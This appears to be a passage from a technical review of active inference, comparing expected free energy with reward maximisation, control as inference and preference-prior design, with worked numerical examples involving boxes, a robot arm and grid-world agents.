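So far the agent has been uncertain only about a hidden state, but it may also be uncertain about the parameters of its model, such as how often a box gives a reward in the long run. *Novelty* terms favour plans that would provide information about these parameters. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) lists three things that an agent maximises: information about hidden states, information about parameters and the log probability of preferred outcomes.

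A third box shows how novelty declines. Its payout rate is fixed but unknown, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The preference cost is again 0.780 nats. The first opening is expected to give 0.193 nats of information about the rate, so the EFE is 0.587 and the agent chooses this box over box 1. After ten openings, five of them with a prize, the next is expected to give only 0.040 nats, so the EFE rises to 0.740 and the agent goes back to box 1.

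Researchers differ in which parameters they include and how. Torresan and colleagues subtract two novelty terms, one for the parameters that link states to observations and one for the parameters that govern transitions. Nuijten and de Vries get the information about transitions from the entropy of the predicted next state. Part of that entropy is noise in the environment, and the rest is information the next state would give about the parameters. If the noise is the same everywhere, only that information affects the choice of plan.

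Nuijten and de Vries also identify a flaw in adding up the information gain from each step without updating beliefs between steps. The sum counts the gain from a region again for every step the agent plans to be there. For a plan to open box 2 twice, the sum would be 1.386 nats, although the second opening would provide no new information.

### The dark room

The dark-room objection can also be put in terms of entropy. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) describes a system as surviving by maintaining a low-entropy distribution over the states it occupies, and an agent that stayed in a dark, empty room would have such a distribution.

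Friston and colleagues reply that hunger and thirst soon become surprising, but whether they do depends on which distribution defines surprise. After an hour in the dark, a model that learns from experience predicts the next black image almost with certainty, so the image's surprisal under that model is close to zero. Darkness stays surprising only under a preference prior that gives it a low probability and stays fixed during that hour.

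The information term can make a robot look for the door of a room without any help from the preferences. Suppose the robot is next to a light switch and does not know whether the door is on its left or its right. With the light on, its camera shows the correct side nine times in ten. The possible images are black, door on the left and door on the right. If the preference prior gives each image a probability of one third, staying in the dark has an EFE of 1.099 nats. Switching on the light leaves the preference term unchanged but yields 0.368 nats of information, which lowers the EFE to 0.731, so the robot switches it on.

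Suppose the prior instead gives the black image a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Staying in the dark then has an EFE of 0.693, and switching on the light has one of 1.386 − 0.368 = 1.018, so the robot stays in the dark. The two priors lead to opposite behaviour, although both look neutral, since one treats all three images alike and the other treats light and dark alike. Curiosity can change which action the robot chooses, but even according to the reply to the dark-room problem, avoiding surprise is not enough to produce sensible behaviour. The prior has to rule out the dark room, so whoever sets it has to anticipate that problem.

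### Wishful planning

A different problem arises if planning can alter the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Suppose the arm can leave the cup on the table or throw it at the shelf. A throw has a 20% chance of putting the cup on the shelf and an 80% chance of breaking it. Under the preferences from the start of this section, the expected surprise is 2.41 nats for leaving the cup and 0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8 × 4.61 = 3.71 nats for throwing it. The arm should leave the cup on the table, even when information gain is included.

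Ordinary variational inference can give another answer. It searches for the beliefs that best fit the model and the preferences together, including beliefs about where the cup will land. These beliefs can depart from the learned odds, with a penalty equal to the divergence from them. If the agent believes that a throw succeeds 96% of the time, the divergence is 1.37 nats and the expected preference penalty falls to 0.30. The total of 1.67 is lower than the 2.41 for leaving the cup, so the agent throws it, even though real throws still break the cup four times in five.

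Researchers call this *optimistic inference*. The reasoning is sound when it concerns the past. Someone who hears that a friend won the lottery can infer that the friend bought a ticket, but the friend's win isn't a reason to buy one.

The remedy is to hold the transition model fixed during planning, so the agent can change only its actions. Nuijten and de Vries argue that the noise in the transitions is a property of the environment, which the agent can neither control nor infer by planning. Mazzaglia and colleagues impose the same constraint by setting the divergence between the planned states and the model's predicted states to zero. The agent may still revise its transition model between plans, because those revisions come from new data and not from its preferences.

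Others leave the beliefs free and add a correction to the objective. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues proposed a correction that penalises uncertainty about actions. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries tested it in a grid world where an agent that sees only the nine squares around it must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agent succeeded in 89 of 100 episodes with the correction and 4 of 100 without it.

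### Does expected free energy follow from the free-energy principle?

Supporters of active inference usually justify the EFE with an argument from consistency. An agent that minimises free energy must expect its future actions to minimise free energy too, so it should regard plans with a low G as probable. Millidge and colleagues object that this argument requires *some* free energy of the future but does not show that this quantity has to be G.

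They propose what they consider a more natural candidate, the *free energy of the future*:

E_q(o,s|π)[ln q(s | o, π) − ln p̃(o, s)]

This quantity differs from G only in its first term, which uses the belief *after* the observation, as ordinary variational free energy does. Subtracting the information gain from this quantity gives G. On this account, the agent is curious because G is defined to include the information gain, not because curiosity emerges from minimising free energy.

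Millidge and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they conclude that the free energy of the future actively discourages exploration. They point to one way of splitting it that includes a term penalizing information gain. But their appendix shows that if inference is exact, the whole expression reduces to the preference term, which neither rewards nor penalizes information. Their main point still holds, because an agent indifferent to information would open box 1.

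They also object that G is a bound in the wrong direction. Variational free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, which is why agents minimise it. G is the expected surprisal under the preference prior minus the information gain, so with exact inference it is a lower bound on that surprisal. Box 2 has the lower G (0.087 against 0.696) but the higher expected surprisal (0.780 against 0.696), so minimising G selects the more surprising box. G can be an upper bound if the error in the agent's beliefs is larger than the information gain, but Millidge and colleagues expect this to be rare, since inference reduces the error while the agent seeks out information.

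To keep exploration on a firmer footing, they suggest minimising the divergence between the predicted future and the desired one, KL(q(o, s | π) ‖ p̃(o, s)), which they call the *free energy of the expected future*. It contains the same information gain as G and turns into ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so one objective covers both perception and planning. They describe it as a relatively straightforward replacement for the EFE. In the two-box problem, however, it reverses the decision:

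| Objective | Box 1 | Box 2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy of the future | 0.696 | 0.780 | Box 1 |
| Expected free energy | 0.696 | 0.087 | Box 2 |
| Free energy of the expected future | 0.023 | 0.087 | Box 1 |

The new objective equals G without the ambiguity term, so it no longer penalises box 1 for being unpredictable. It favours the box whose probabilities are closest to 0.7 and 0.3. In his thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, Millidge (2021) develops this into a general distinction between "evidence" objectives, which make preferred outcomes as likely as possible, and "divergence" objectives, which match a whole distribution. He uses the distinction to explain where many exploration terms come from in both reinforcement learning and active inference.

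Supporters of the EFE have derived it in other ways. Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) states that the EFE is an upper bound on the surprisal of a future state. This is the reverse of what Millidge and colleagues found, but it applies to physical systems that settle into a steady state. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) derives the EFE from the probabilities of whole paths through time, under added constraints on the system. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the EFE a "fairly universal objective function" for selecting such paths. Millidge and colleagues allow that a deeper connection may exist in continuous time, where the free energy principle originated.

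These physical derivations are of limited help to an engineer. In de Vries's statement of the principle, systems that maintain themselves can, under suitable assumptions, be described *as if* they minimise free energy. A robot arm with a preference prior from its designer may not satisfy those assumptions, in which case the principle does not determine how to score its plans. Millidge and colleagues dispute only the claim that the EFE is the one objective theory requires, and do not object to using it as a practical way to encourage exploration.

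### Planning as variational inference

More recent work takes the EFE as given and shows how to minimise it with the ordinary tools of variational inference. A first version of the result appeared as the "Expected Free Energy theorem" in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), and Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries published a revised version with experiments in 2026. They multiply the generative model by the preference prior and by three additional factors, which they call *epistemic priors*:

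- a factor for plans, which grows with the entropy of the future states and so favours plans that keep options open;
- a factor for states, which favours states with predictable observations;
- a factor for pairs of states and observations, which favours those that teach the agent about the parameters.

The variational free energy of this enlarged model equals the average expected free energy (EFE) of the plans plus a complexity term for changing beliefs, up to a constant.

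This does not settle the dispute with Millidge and colleagues, because Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the epistemic priors to make the EFE appear. One could turn almost any planning cost into a free energy by adding a factor proportional to exp(−cost). The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still computing, whereas an ordinary prior is fixed beforehand. The agent therefore has to search for beliefs that are consistent with the priors they generate. In the tests, standard gradient methods found such beliefs reliably.

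*Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) replaced the epistemic priors with entropy terms added directly to the free energy, which makes it easier to compare active inference with other planning methods. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) showed that proper planning needs both the terms for the EFE and the correction against wishful thinking. In the table, a is the action, s′ the previous state and θ the parameters, and each row keeps the terms of the rows above.

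| Term added to the free energy | Resulting method |
|---|---|
| None | Ordinary inference, prone to wishful planning |
| + H(a given s′) | Maximises the expected log preference |
| − H(s given s′ and a) | Minimises risk |
| + 2H(o given s and θ) − H(o given s) | Minimises the full EFE |

The last row contains both the penalty for ambiguity and the credit for novelty. The 2025 formula had only the penalty, because the novelty term cancelled out. The theory is still changing, and an October 2026 extension, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing*, adds a separate epistemic prior for the transition parameters.

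The tables of entropies show that active inference differs only slightly from related methods. According to Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, the generative model and the roles of its variables are modelling choices open to any planner, and only the choice of entropy terms is specific to active inference.

Those terms do change behaviour. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries placed an agent in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one of the two arms and a cue elsewhere that revealed which. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 episodes. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time, whether or not it had the correction against wishful planning. In the key-and-door task, the epistemic priors did not improve performance over the correction alone, because the agent saw the key and the door as it moved around and did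 not need to search for information.

Another maze, with random transitions, exposed a weakness in scoring fixed plans by their EFE. The agent could settle for a safe reward of 0.33 or try for a reward of 1, which required consulting a cue and then reacting to where the random transitions had put it. An agent that scored fixed plans consulted the cue in only 66% of episodes and reached the correct goal in 61%, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot adapt to what the agent sees along the way. An agent with the epistemic priors consulted the cue and reached the correct goal every time. Its beliefs linked each action to the state before it, so it was following a policy in the reinforcement learning sense.

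## Whether a preference differs from a reward mathematically

An outcome's negative log probability under the preference prior, −ln p̃(o), works much like a reward with its sign reversed. Some researchers go further and argue that a preference prior is a reward function in different notation. If they are right, active inference changes how people write goals but not which goals they can express.

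### Turning rewards into preferences and back

The argument starts from the premise that any reward function on outcomes yields a preference prior. For a finite set of outcomes, the designer sets

p̃(o) = exp(r(o)/τ) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(r/τ) over all outcomes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The *temperature* τ controls how strongly the prior favours the best outcome. The table converts a reward of 1 for the cup on the shelf, 0 for the table and −1 for a broken cup.

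| Outcome | Reward | Preference at τ = 4 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Table | 0 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Broken | −1 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0003 |

A preference can also be converted into a reward, with r(o) = ln p̃(o). Preferences of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01 become rewards of −0.11, −2.41 and −4.61. Adding 4.61 to each reward gives 4.50, 2.20 and 0.

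The last premise is that expected reward and expected log preference rank plans in the same order. A plan's expected log preference is E[r]/τ − ln Z, and ln Z is the same for every plan. The order is also the same for preferences over camera images. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) converts these preferences to an ordinary reward on states and actions by averaging over the next states and the observations they produce.

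The last premise holds only if all plans have the same number of steps. Log preferences subtract ln Z from the score at every step, which is 1.41 nats at τ = 1. Suppose an episode lasts ten steps but ends immediately if the cup breaks. Under the original reward, leaving the cup on the table scores 0 and breaking it on the first step scores −1. Under the log preferences, leaving it scores −14.1 and breaking it scores −2.41, so the arm smashes the cup to end the episode. The designer can prevent this by adding ln Z back at each step or by letting the episode continue after the cup breaks.

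The argument is sound under that condition, but it covers only the preference term of the expected free energy (EFE). Information gain and the entropy of outcomes need separate treatment.

### Control as inference

Reinforcement learning has its own way of turning rewards into probabilities, called *control as inference*. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) adds a yes-or-no variable to the model at each step for whether that step was "optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(r), where r is the reward at that step, so a reward of 0 gives a probability of 1 and a reward of −1 gives 0.37. Rewards must not be positive, which the designer can ensure by subtracting the largest reward from all of them. The agent then assumes that every step was optimal and infers which actions it must have taken.

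When the result of each action is certain, this inference gives a policy that maximises expected reward plus the entropy of its actions. The agent therefore varies its actions when several are almost equally good. A temperature τ multiplies the entropy term, and as τ approaches zero the agent becomes an ordinary reward maximiser.

When actions have uncertain results, the same inference leads to wishful planning, and the arm again throws the cup at the shelf. Levine corrects this the same way active inference does, by holding the transitions fixed.

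*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) traces the main difference between the two methods to where the goal enters the model. Control as inference puts the goal in the likelihood of the optimality variable and leaves the model of observations accurate. Active inference puts it in the prior over observations, which biases the model. The paper shows that a variant of active inference with the goal in the likelihood has exactly the same objective as control as inference in fully observed problems. Other differences are easier to remove because, as the paper notes, either method can infer plans or policies, and control as inference extends to hidden states.

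Millidge and colleagues also state that control as inference penalises ambiguous observations and active inference does not. That depends on how one writes the EFE, because information gain is the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. If both methods use the same log preferences to score one step of a fixed plan, the scores are

control as inference: −E[ln p̃(o)] + ambiguity

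expected free energy: −E[ln p̃(o)] + ambiguity − H(o)

so they differ only by H(o), the entropy of the predicted observations. This term decides what the robot beside the light switch does. When the robot has equal preferences for all three images, staying in the dark scores 1.099 on both formulas. Switching on the light scores 1.424 under control as inference and 0.731 under the EFE. Only the active inference agent switches it on.

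Other researchers have also found active inference close to control as inference. In *Active Inference or Control as Inference?*, Watson, Imohiosen and Peters (2020) start from control as inference with hidden states and derive a formulation equivalent to active inference. In *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, Gottwald and Braun (2020) show that one published version of active inference is a special case of control as inference. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) classifies active inference as a form of control as inference that needs no explicit reward function. But the paper's model contains a factor for preferred observations, whose logarithm can serve as a reward.

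### When active inference maximises reward

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) showed when an active inference agent acts exactly as a reward maximiser would. They considered problems with finitely many states and actions, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. The agent knows the transition probabilities and the reward R(s) of each state, and its preference prior is proportional to exp(R(s)/τ). They judged policies by *Bellman optimality*. A policy is Bellman optimal if, from every state and at every step, it earns at least as much expected future reward as any other policy.

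If the agent sees the state directly, the EFE of a plan is the divergence of the predicted states from the preferred ones. Multiplying by τ and dropping a constant gives

τG = −E[R] − τH(s)

where H(s) is the entropy of the predicted sequence of states. As τ approaches zero, the entropy term vanishes and the plan with the lowest EFE is one with the highest expected reward. Entropy then only breaks ties, in favour of the plan that keeps more options open.

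At higher temperatures, the agent can choose a plan with a lower expected reward. Suppose plan A always reaches a state with a reward of 1, and plan B reaches one of two equally likely states, each with a reward of 0.8. The agent chooses plan B whenever the temperature τ is above 0.2/ln 2, or about 0.29. With finitely many plans, some temperature above zero is always low enough for the agent to choose a plan with the highest expected reward, but how low depends on how close the best plans' expected rewards are.

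Even at a low temperature, an agent that scores fixed sequences of actions can fail to maximize expected reward. Suppose a robot can either take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 or enter one of two rooms at random. Each room has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 in the first room and 0 in the second, and the right lever does the reverse. A lever chosen in advance gives 0.5 on average, so a robot that plans fixed sequences takes the 0.6. A robot that looked at the room before choosing a lever would always get 1.

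*Sophisticated inference* solves this problem by planning recursively. The agent works out the best last action for every situation it might be in, then the best action before that, and so on back to the present. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the zero-temperature limit, this is the same as backward induction, a standard way of computing optimal policies.

| What the agent observes | Ordinary planning over fixed sequences | Recursive planning |
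|---|---|---|
| The full state | Optimal one step ahead, no guarantee beyond | Optimal over any finite number of steps |
| Part of the state, with exact inference | Optimal one step ahead, no guarantee beyond | Optimal over any finite number of steps |

With hidden states, the EFE also contains an ambiguity term, which also vanishes relative to the reward. Exact inference is the harder condition to meet. Da Costa and colleagues note that the published algorithm for sophisticated inference generally only approximates it, so in practice the result depends on how good the approximation is.

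The theorem establishes that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation when every term except the preference term is made negligible, so it does not cover an agent with moderate preferences such as 0.7 and 0.3. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) shows that, without any temperature limit, a recursive agent with a discounted EFE and an infinite time horizon maximises the reward ln p̃(s) if each action has only one possible result. The next state then has no entropy, so only the preferences can distinguish one action from another.

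### Information gain as a reward on beliefs

Information gain cannot be a reward on states. When the agent opens box 2 for the second time, it may find the same prize as before, but it learns nothing, because its belief has changed. Wei therefore writes the EFE as a reward on *beliefs*:

R(b, a) = E[ln p̃(o)] + IG(b, a)

where b is the agent's belief about the hidden state and IG is the information that action a is expected to provide. Reinforcement learning already has problems of this type, called ρ-POMDPs, which researchers use for tasks such as exploring an area. So one can still call the whole EFE a reward, but it no longer depends only on the outside world.

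A reward on beliefs can also behave differently from an ordinary reward, under which knowledge is valuable only because it leads to better choices, and an agent that plans well never does worse by knowing more. If the reward includes information gain, an agent unsure between two states can receive up to 0.693 nats for finding out which is true, while an agent that already knows can receive nothing. Wei warns that an agent rewarded for information gain may be distracted from its task.

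An ideal reinforcement learning agent needs no such bonus. It plans how its later choices will depend on what it learns, so its expected reward already includes the value of information. In the two-turn version of the box problem, that value is 0.1 prizes, the difference between 1.3 and 1.2. Researchers call this agent's policy *Bayes-optimal*, but finding it often takes too much computation. An ordinary EFE planner ignores how its beliefs will change during the plan. Wei's main claim is that the information term compensates for this, so the EFE approximates the Bayes-optimal policy.

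The theorem behind this claim compares the EFE planner with one that has no information term. Wei derives an upper bound on how much reward each planner loses relative to the Bayes-optimal policy. The bound is smaller for the EFE planner, but this does not guarantee that it loses less reward. The difference between the bounds is also small. The information term reduces the part of the bound that comes from missing information by a fraction (1 − γ)/(γR_max), where R_max is the largest reward in absolute value. With γ = 0.99 and the cup preferences of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, the reduction is about 0.2%.

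The assumptions are also demanding. One takes for granted that the EFE policy is no worse than its rival on a certain measure of error. Another requires every step to provide at least 2 nats of information, enough to single out one of about seven equally likely possibilities. Box 2 provides 0.693 nats once and then nothing. Wei acknowledges that these assumptions are conservative and that in many environments the value of information soon falls to zero. The box problem lies outside the theorem, but it gives a simple test of the broader claim. The information term makes a one-step planner open box 2 first, which is the Bayes-optimal choice with two turns but the worse choice with one. The designer can correct the one-turn choice by raising the preference for a prize above 0.999, but then the agent also opens box 1 first when it has two turns. Wei similarly concludes that the preferences have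 to be strong enough for reward to outweigh information. The EFE is therefore better described as a rule of thumb for valuing information, which works well when the agent will have time to use what it learns.

The issue remains under recursive planning, because a recursive agent already accounts for how it will use new information and the EFE adds the information gain on top. Wei concludes that the sophisticated version no longer approximates the Bayes-optimal policy in the same sense.

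### Matching and maximising

Suppose an agent has preferences of 0.8 for one outcome and 0.2 for another, and can produce the first with any probability. It maximises expected log preference by always producing the first outcome, but matches the preferred distribution by producing it 80% of the time.

| Probability of the first outcome | Expected log preference | Entropy of outcomes | Divergence from preferences |
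|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.223 | 0.000 | 0.223 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |

The last column follows from the other two, since

KL(q ‖ p̃) = −E_q[ln p̃(o)] − H(q)

Matching a preferred distribution of outcomes and maximising expected reward are objectives that differ by exactly the entropy of the outcomes. An agent that always produces the preferred outcome can therefore match the distribution no better than one that chooses by tossing a coin.

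No fixed reward on the two outcomes can make the 80/20 mix the single best choice. If x is the probability of the first outcome, the expected reward is x·r₁ + (1 − x)·r₂. This is a straight line in x, so it is highest at x = 0 or x = 1, or the same everywhere. The entropy term does not have this limit because it depends on how often the agent itself produces each outcome. A designer could get a similar mix from a reward by giving the agent a memory of past outcomes and rewarding it for keeping them near 80/20, but the memory would make the state larger.

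Active inference agents do not always produce outcomes at the frequencies they prefer. Suppose an agent's preference p̃ gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the agent scores two fixed plans that each lead to one outcome with certainty. The predicted outcomes have zero entropy, so the plans' expected free energies (G) are −ln 0.8 and −ln 0.2. An agent that takes the plan with the lower G always produces the first outcome. An agent that draws its plan with probability proportional to exp(−G) produces it 80% of the time, but so does a control-as-inference agent with ln p̃ as its reward and a temperature of 1.

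Preferences and rewards can lead to different choices when actions have uncertain results. Suppose the arm has preferences of 0.8 for the cup on the shelf and 0.2 for the cup on the table, and can see exactly where the cup is. A firm grip always gets the cup to the shelf. A loose grip gets it there 80% of the time and otherwise leaves it on the table. The firm grip has an EFE of 0.223 and the loose grip has an EFE of zero, so the arm chooses the loose grip. A reward maximiser with the same log preferences would choose the firm one. The arm switches to the firm grip when the preference for the shelf exceeds about 0.92.

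An engineer who writes 0.8 to mean "I much prefer the shelf" would not want the loose grip, but one who wants a robot to inspect one area 80% of the time and another 20% does want matching. An engineer can use the same numbers for either purpose, and the objective determines which one the agent follows. Reinforcement learning can also produce matching through a method called state marginal matching, which trains an agent to visit states in proportion to a target distribution.

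### How much the difference matters

The disagreement is largely about what counts as a reward. If a reward must be a fixed number for each state or outcome, neither information gain nor outcome entropy qualifies, and active inference can express goals that a reward cannot. But the whole expected free energy (EFE) is a reward if rewards may also depend on the agent's beliefs and on how often the agent produces each outcome.

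Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* that distributions are more flexible, because preferences over observations make it easier to model and learn rewards that are not a single number or do not simply increase with some quantity. A heating system with a preferred temperature of 21 degrees has a reward of the second kind. But if the preference prior is a bell curve around 21 degrees, its logarithm is an ordinary reward that falls with the square of the distance from 21. A joint preference over temperature and humidity also gives a single number for each pair of readings. A distribution may be a convenient way to write such goals, but it expresses more than a scalar reward only if the agent tries to match it.

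Tschantz and colleagues' objective, the free energy of the expected future, does include matching, but their experiments do not test whether this flexibility is useful. In three of the four environments, they treated the task's existing reward as another observation and gave the agent preferences over it. The fourth, a maze, had no reward and tested only exploration.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, accept that the contrast between a reward and a log preference is "in one sense" a false distinction. However, they see a real difference between matching a preferred distribution of outcomes and maximising reward. They note that if every outcome has the same reward, every policy is equally good for a reward maximiser, whereas an active inference agent with equal preferences still seeks information. In their simulations, the active inference agent sought information after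 they removed the reward, and a simple model-free learner did not. A Bayesian reinforcement learning agent, which kept track of its uncertainty and acted on models drawn at random from its beliefs, also sought information, so the behaviour does not require a preference prior.

Gottwald and Braun question the use of a desired distribution at all, since control as inference plans with probabilities without one. The loose-grip example supports their doubt because it shows that a designer can get distribution matching without asking for it.

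Sajid and colleagues also argue that active inference avoids the problem of poorly specified rewards by replacing the reward function with prior beliefs about preferred outcomes. The conversion at the start of this section counts against this claim. At τ = 1, it turns the rewards that kept one agent at the water in Booth and colleagues' study into preferences of 0.07 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.26 for only hungry, 0.14 for only thirsty and 0.53 for neither. These preferences look as sensible as the rewards did, but an agent that maximises expected log preference will still drink forever.

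## Who supplies the preferences, and what can go wrong with them

A faulty reward is still faulty after it is turned into a preference prior. Active inference can therefore improve on reward design only if its preferences come from a better source or if people have to supply fewer of them, and its supporters claim both.

### The case for a fixed objective

De Vries makes the most careful engineering case for active inference. In reinforcement learning, a practitioner has to design the agent's objective for each problem. An active inference agent always minimises the same quantity, variational free energy, which measures only how good its beliefs are. Everything specific to the task is in a part of the generative model that de Vries calls the preference model. Engineers therefore need only one objective and one method of computation for perception, learning, planning and control, with no separate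 layer for rewards. De Vries also argues that a standard reinforcement learning agent has no principled way to resolve uncertainty about whether its reward function is correct, because that function lies outside its reasoning.

The argument about a fixed objective is weaker than it seems, because reinforcement learning also has a fixed objective, the expected discounted return, and only the reward changes from task to task. De Vries acknowledges assuming that a practitioner specifies both the predictive model and the preference model. In an example with robot footballers, the preferred states include a good scoring position, recovery of the ball and defensive cover. Somebody has to decide how much a scoring position is worth compared with a gap in the defence, just as a reward designer has to choose weights. Ideally, De Vries suggests, people would specify only high-level wishes, such as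 how a room should look after a cleaning robot has finished, and the agent would learn the structure of the rest of its model. This would save a lot of modelling, but the goal would still come from a person. De Vries describes the engineering case as "largely unvalidated" so far.

The point about doubt is more promising. Suppose the arm's model allows that its owner may want the cup either on the shelf or in the sink. The answer to a question can then provide up to 0.693 nats of information, so the arm may ask before it moves. But the designer must model how the owner's answers depend on the owner's wishes. Reinforcement learning researchers can do the same, for instance with inverse reward design.

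Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, makes the bolder claim that active inference would remove the need to tune rewards by hand. David Silver and Richard Sutton had proposed that AI agents should learn mainly from their own experience, because high-quality human data is running out. Wen objects that somebody would still have to tune a reward for each user's goal, so the bottleneck would only move from preparing data to preparing rewards. Wen's example is an automated laboratory assistant that has to complete an enzyme assay efficiently when the sample unexpectedly turns acidic. An assistant rewarded for speed may pour in concentrated base and splash corrosive liquid. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but Wen points out that they would have to anticipate every possible accident. The active inference version first measures the acidity, which reduces its uncertainty, and then adds the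 base slowly, because its preferences include avoiding spills and protecting the enzyme.

Measuring first is a benefit of the information term. But the two safety preferences are as hand-made as the penalties, and whoever wrote them had to think of spills and damaged enzymes in advance. The assistant's choice also depends on the numbers assigned to the preferences. Suppose that pouring quickly finishes the assay nine times in ten and otherwise causes a spill, while adding the base slowly is safe but always misses the deadline. Suppose also that the designer sets preferences of 0.6 for a finished assay, 0.3 for an unfinished one and 0.1 for a spill. The predicted outcomes then diverge from the preferences by 0.36 nats for pouring quickly and 1.20 nats for the slow method, so the assistant pours quickly. If the designer keeps the other two preferences in the same proportion, the assistant switches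 to the slow method only when the preference for a spill falls below about 1 in 40,000.

### Four kinds of preference in a nine-tile grid

Torresan and colleagues argue that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function", and that goals do not emerge from free energy minimisation alone. They support this view with an experiment on how the form of the preferences affects learning.

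The agents started in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid with no obstacles and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could see which tile they were on but had to learn where each move led. An episode lasted five steps, which allowed four moves, and with four directions to choose from there were 256 possible plans. Only six reached the goal, each a different ordering of two moves down and two to the right.

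Torresan and colleagues varied the preferences in two ways. *Hard* preferences put nearly all the probability on one tile, and *soft* preferences spread it according to distance from that tile. With *goal shaping*, the agent had a different preference for each step, which marked a route of intermediate targets. Without it, the agent preferred the final tile at every step. They compare soft preferences to dense rewards, hard preferences to sparse rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping. They trained ten agents with each of the four combinations for 200 episodes.

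| Preferences | Success | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with goal shaping | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth | Settled on one route |
| Soft, with goal shaping | Slower to learn, with occasional failures even after episode 17 | Settled on one route |
| Hard, without goal shaping | At least 60% of agents in most later episodes, after a drop around episode 50 | Found all six routes |
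| Soft, without goal shaping | Similar, with a deeper drop around episode 50 | Found all six routes |

Without goal shaping, agents with soft preferences spent 15% of their time on the goal tile, and those with hard preferences spent 14.2%. A perfect agent would spend 20%, because it reaches the goal on the last of five steps. With ten agents of each kind, such a small difference is weak evidence about which is better.

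The perfect record of the agents with hard preferences and goal shaping is less impressive than it looks, because the designer had already worked out the route and specified it tile by tile. This form of goal shaping also changes the task more than good reward shaping does. Potential-based shaping would have left all six routes equally good, but the intermediate targets made five of them worse than the sixth. The agents without these targets learned more about where each move led. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might therefore cope better with a blocked path, though the experiment did not test this.

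### Why an untried plan can look best

Agents without goal shaping often gave failing plans a higher probability than successful ones. The cause is the risk term of the expected free energy (EFE), which measures how far the predicted states diverge from the preferred ones. When an agent has rarely tried a plan, its forecast of where the plan leads is spread over many tiles. Such a forecast diverges less from a sharply peaked preference than one concentrated on the wrong tile.

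A successful plan spends most of its steps away from the goal tile. Suppose the preference prior gives the goal tile a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight tiles 0.01, at every step. If the agent knows that a four-step plan will succeed, its forecast diverges from the preferences by 4.61 nats at each of the three steps on other tiles and by 0.08 nats at the goal. For an untried plan, the agent gives all nine tiles equal probability, and this forecast diverges from the preferences by only 1.91 nats per step.

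| Plan | Preference cost alone | Risk | Risk with goal shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to reach the goal | 13.90 | 13.90 | 0.33 |
| Known to stay at the start | 18.42 | 18.42 | 18.42 |
| Never tried | 16.41 | 7.62 | 7.62 |

A reward maximiser whose reward is the log preferences would rank the plans by the first column and choose the successful one. The risk term also favours forecasts with higher entropy, and the untried plan's entropy of about 2.2 nats per step reverses the order. Goal shaping removes the problem because the successful plan then keeps the agent on a preferred tile at every step.

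Torresan and colleagues see a useful side to this, since it pushes the agent to try unfamiliar plans and learn what they do. Two other parts of the agent limited the damage. Plans with vague forecasts had a high variational free energy, which made them less probable. The agent also chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans that included it as the next step, rather than following the single most probable plan. The six successful plans together usually outweighed the failing ones. Softer preferences can reduce the effect too. But the agent still made some mistaken moves, which caused the drops in performance. A bad plan in a grid wastes one episode, but a robot arm could break something if it rates an untried movement above one known to work.

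### Where preferences come from

Larger active inference agents commonly take their preferences from a reward function. As Torresan and colleagues describe, the agent receives the environment's reward as one of its observations, and the preference prior marks high rewards as probable. Someone still has to design the reward, as in reinforcement learning, and whether the agent's preferences are hard or soft depends on whether that reward is sparse or dense. Researchers have also tried three sources of preferences that do not require a formula.

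| Source of preferences | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| Environment rewards treated as observations | A complete reward function, and a prior that favours high rewards |
| Goal images | A picture of the finished task, as in the work of Mazzaglia and colleagues |
| Expert demonstrations | Recordings of an expert who can already do the task |
| The agent's own history | No goal, but the categories that the agent counts, its learning rate and the surroundings in which it forms its habits |

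Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, treat setting preferences as the same problem as designing rewards, and they learn the preferences from demonstrations. Earlier agents often used a bell curve around the goal position as their preference at every step. This misleads the agent in the mountain-car problem, where it first has to drive away from the goal. Shin and colleagues therefore trained a network on 5,000 pairs of consecutive observations from expert runs to predict what the expert would see next, and used the prediction as the preference prior. The agent could then prefer the opposite slope when it was at the bottom of the valley, and the hilltop later on. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learned to maximise the log preference plus an information term.

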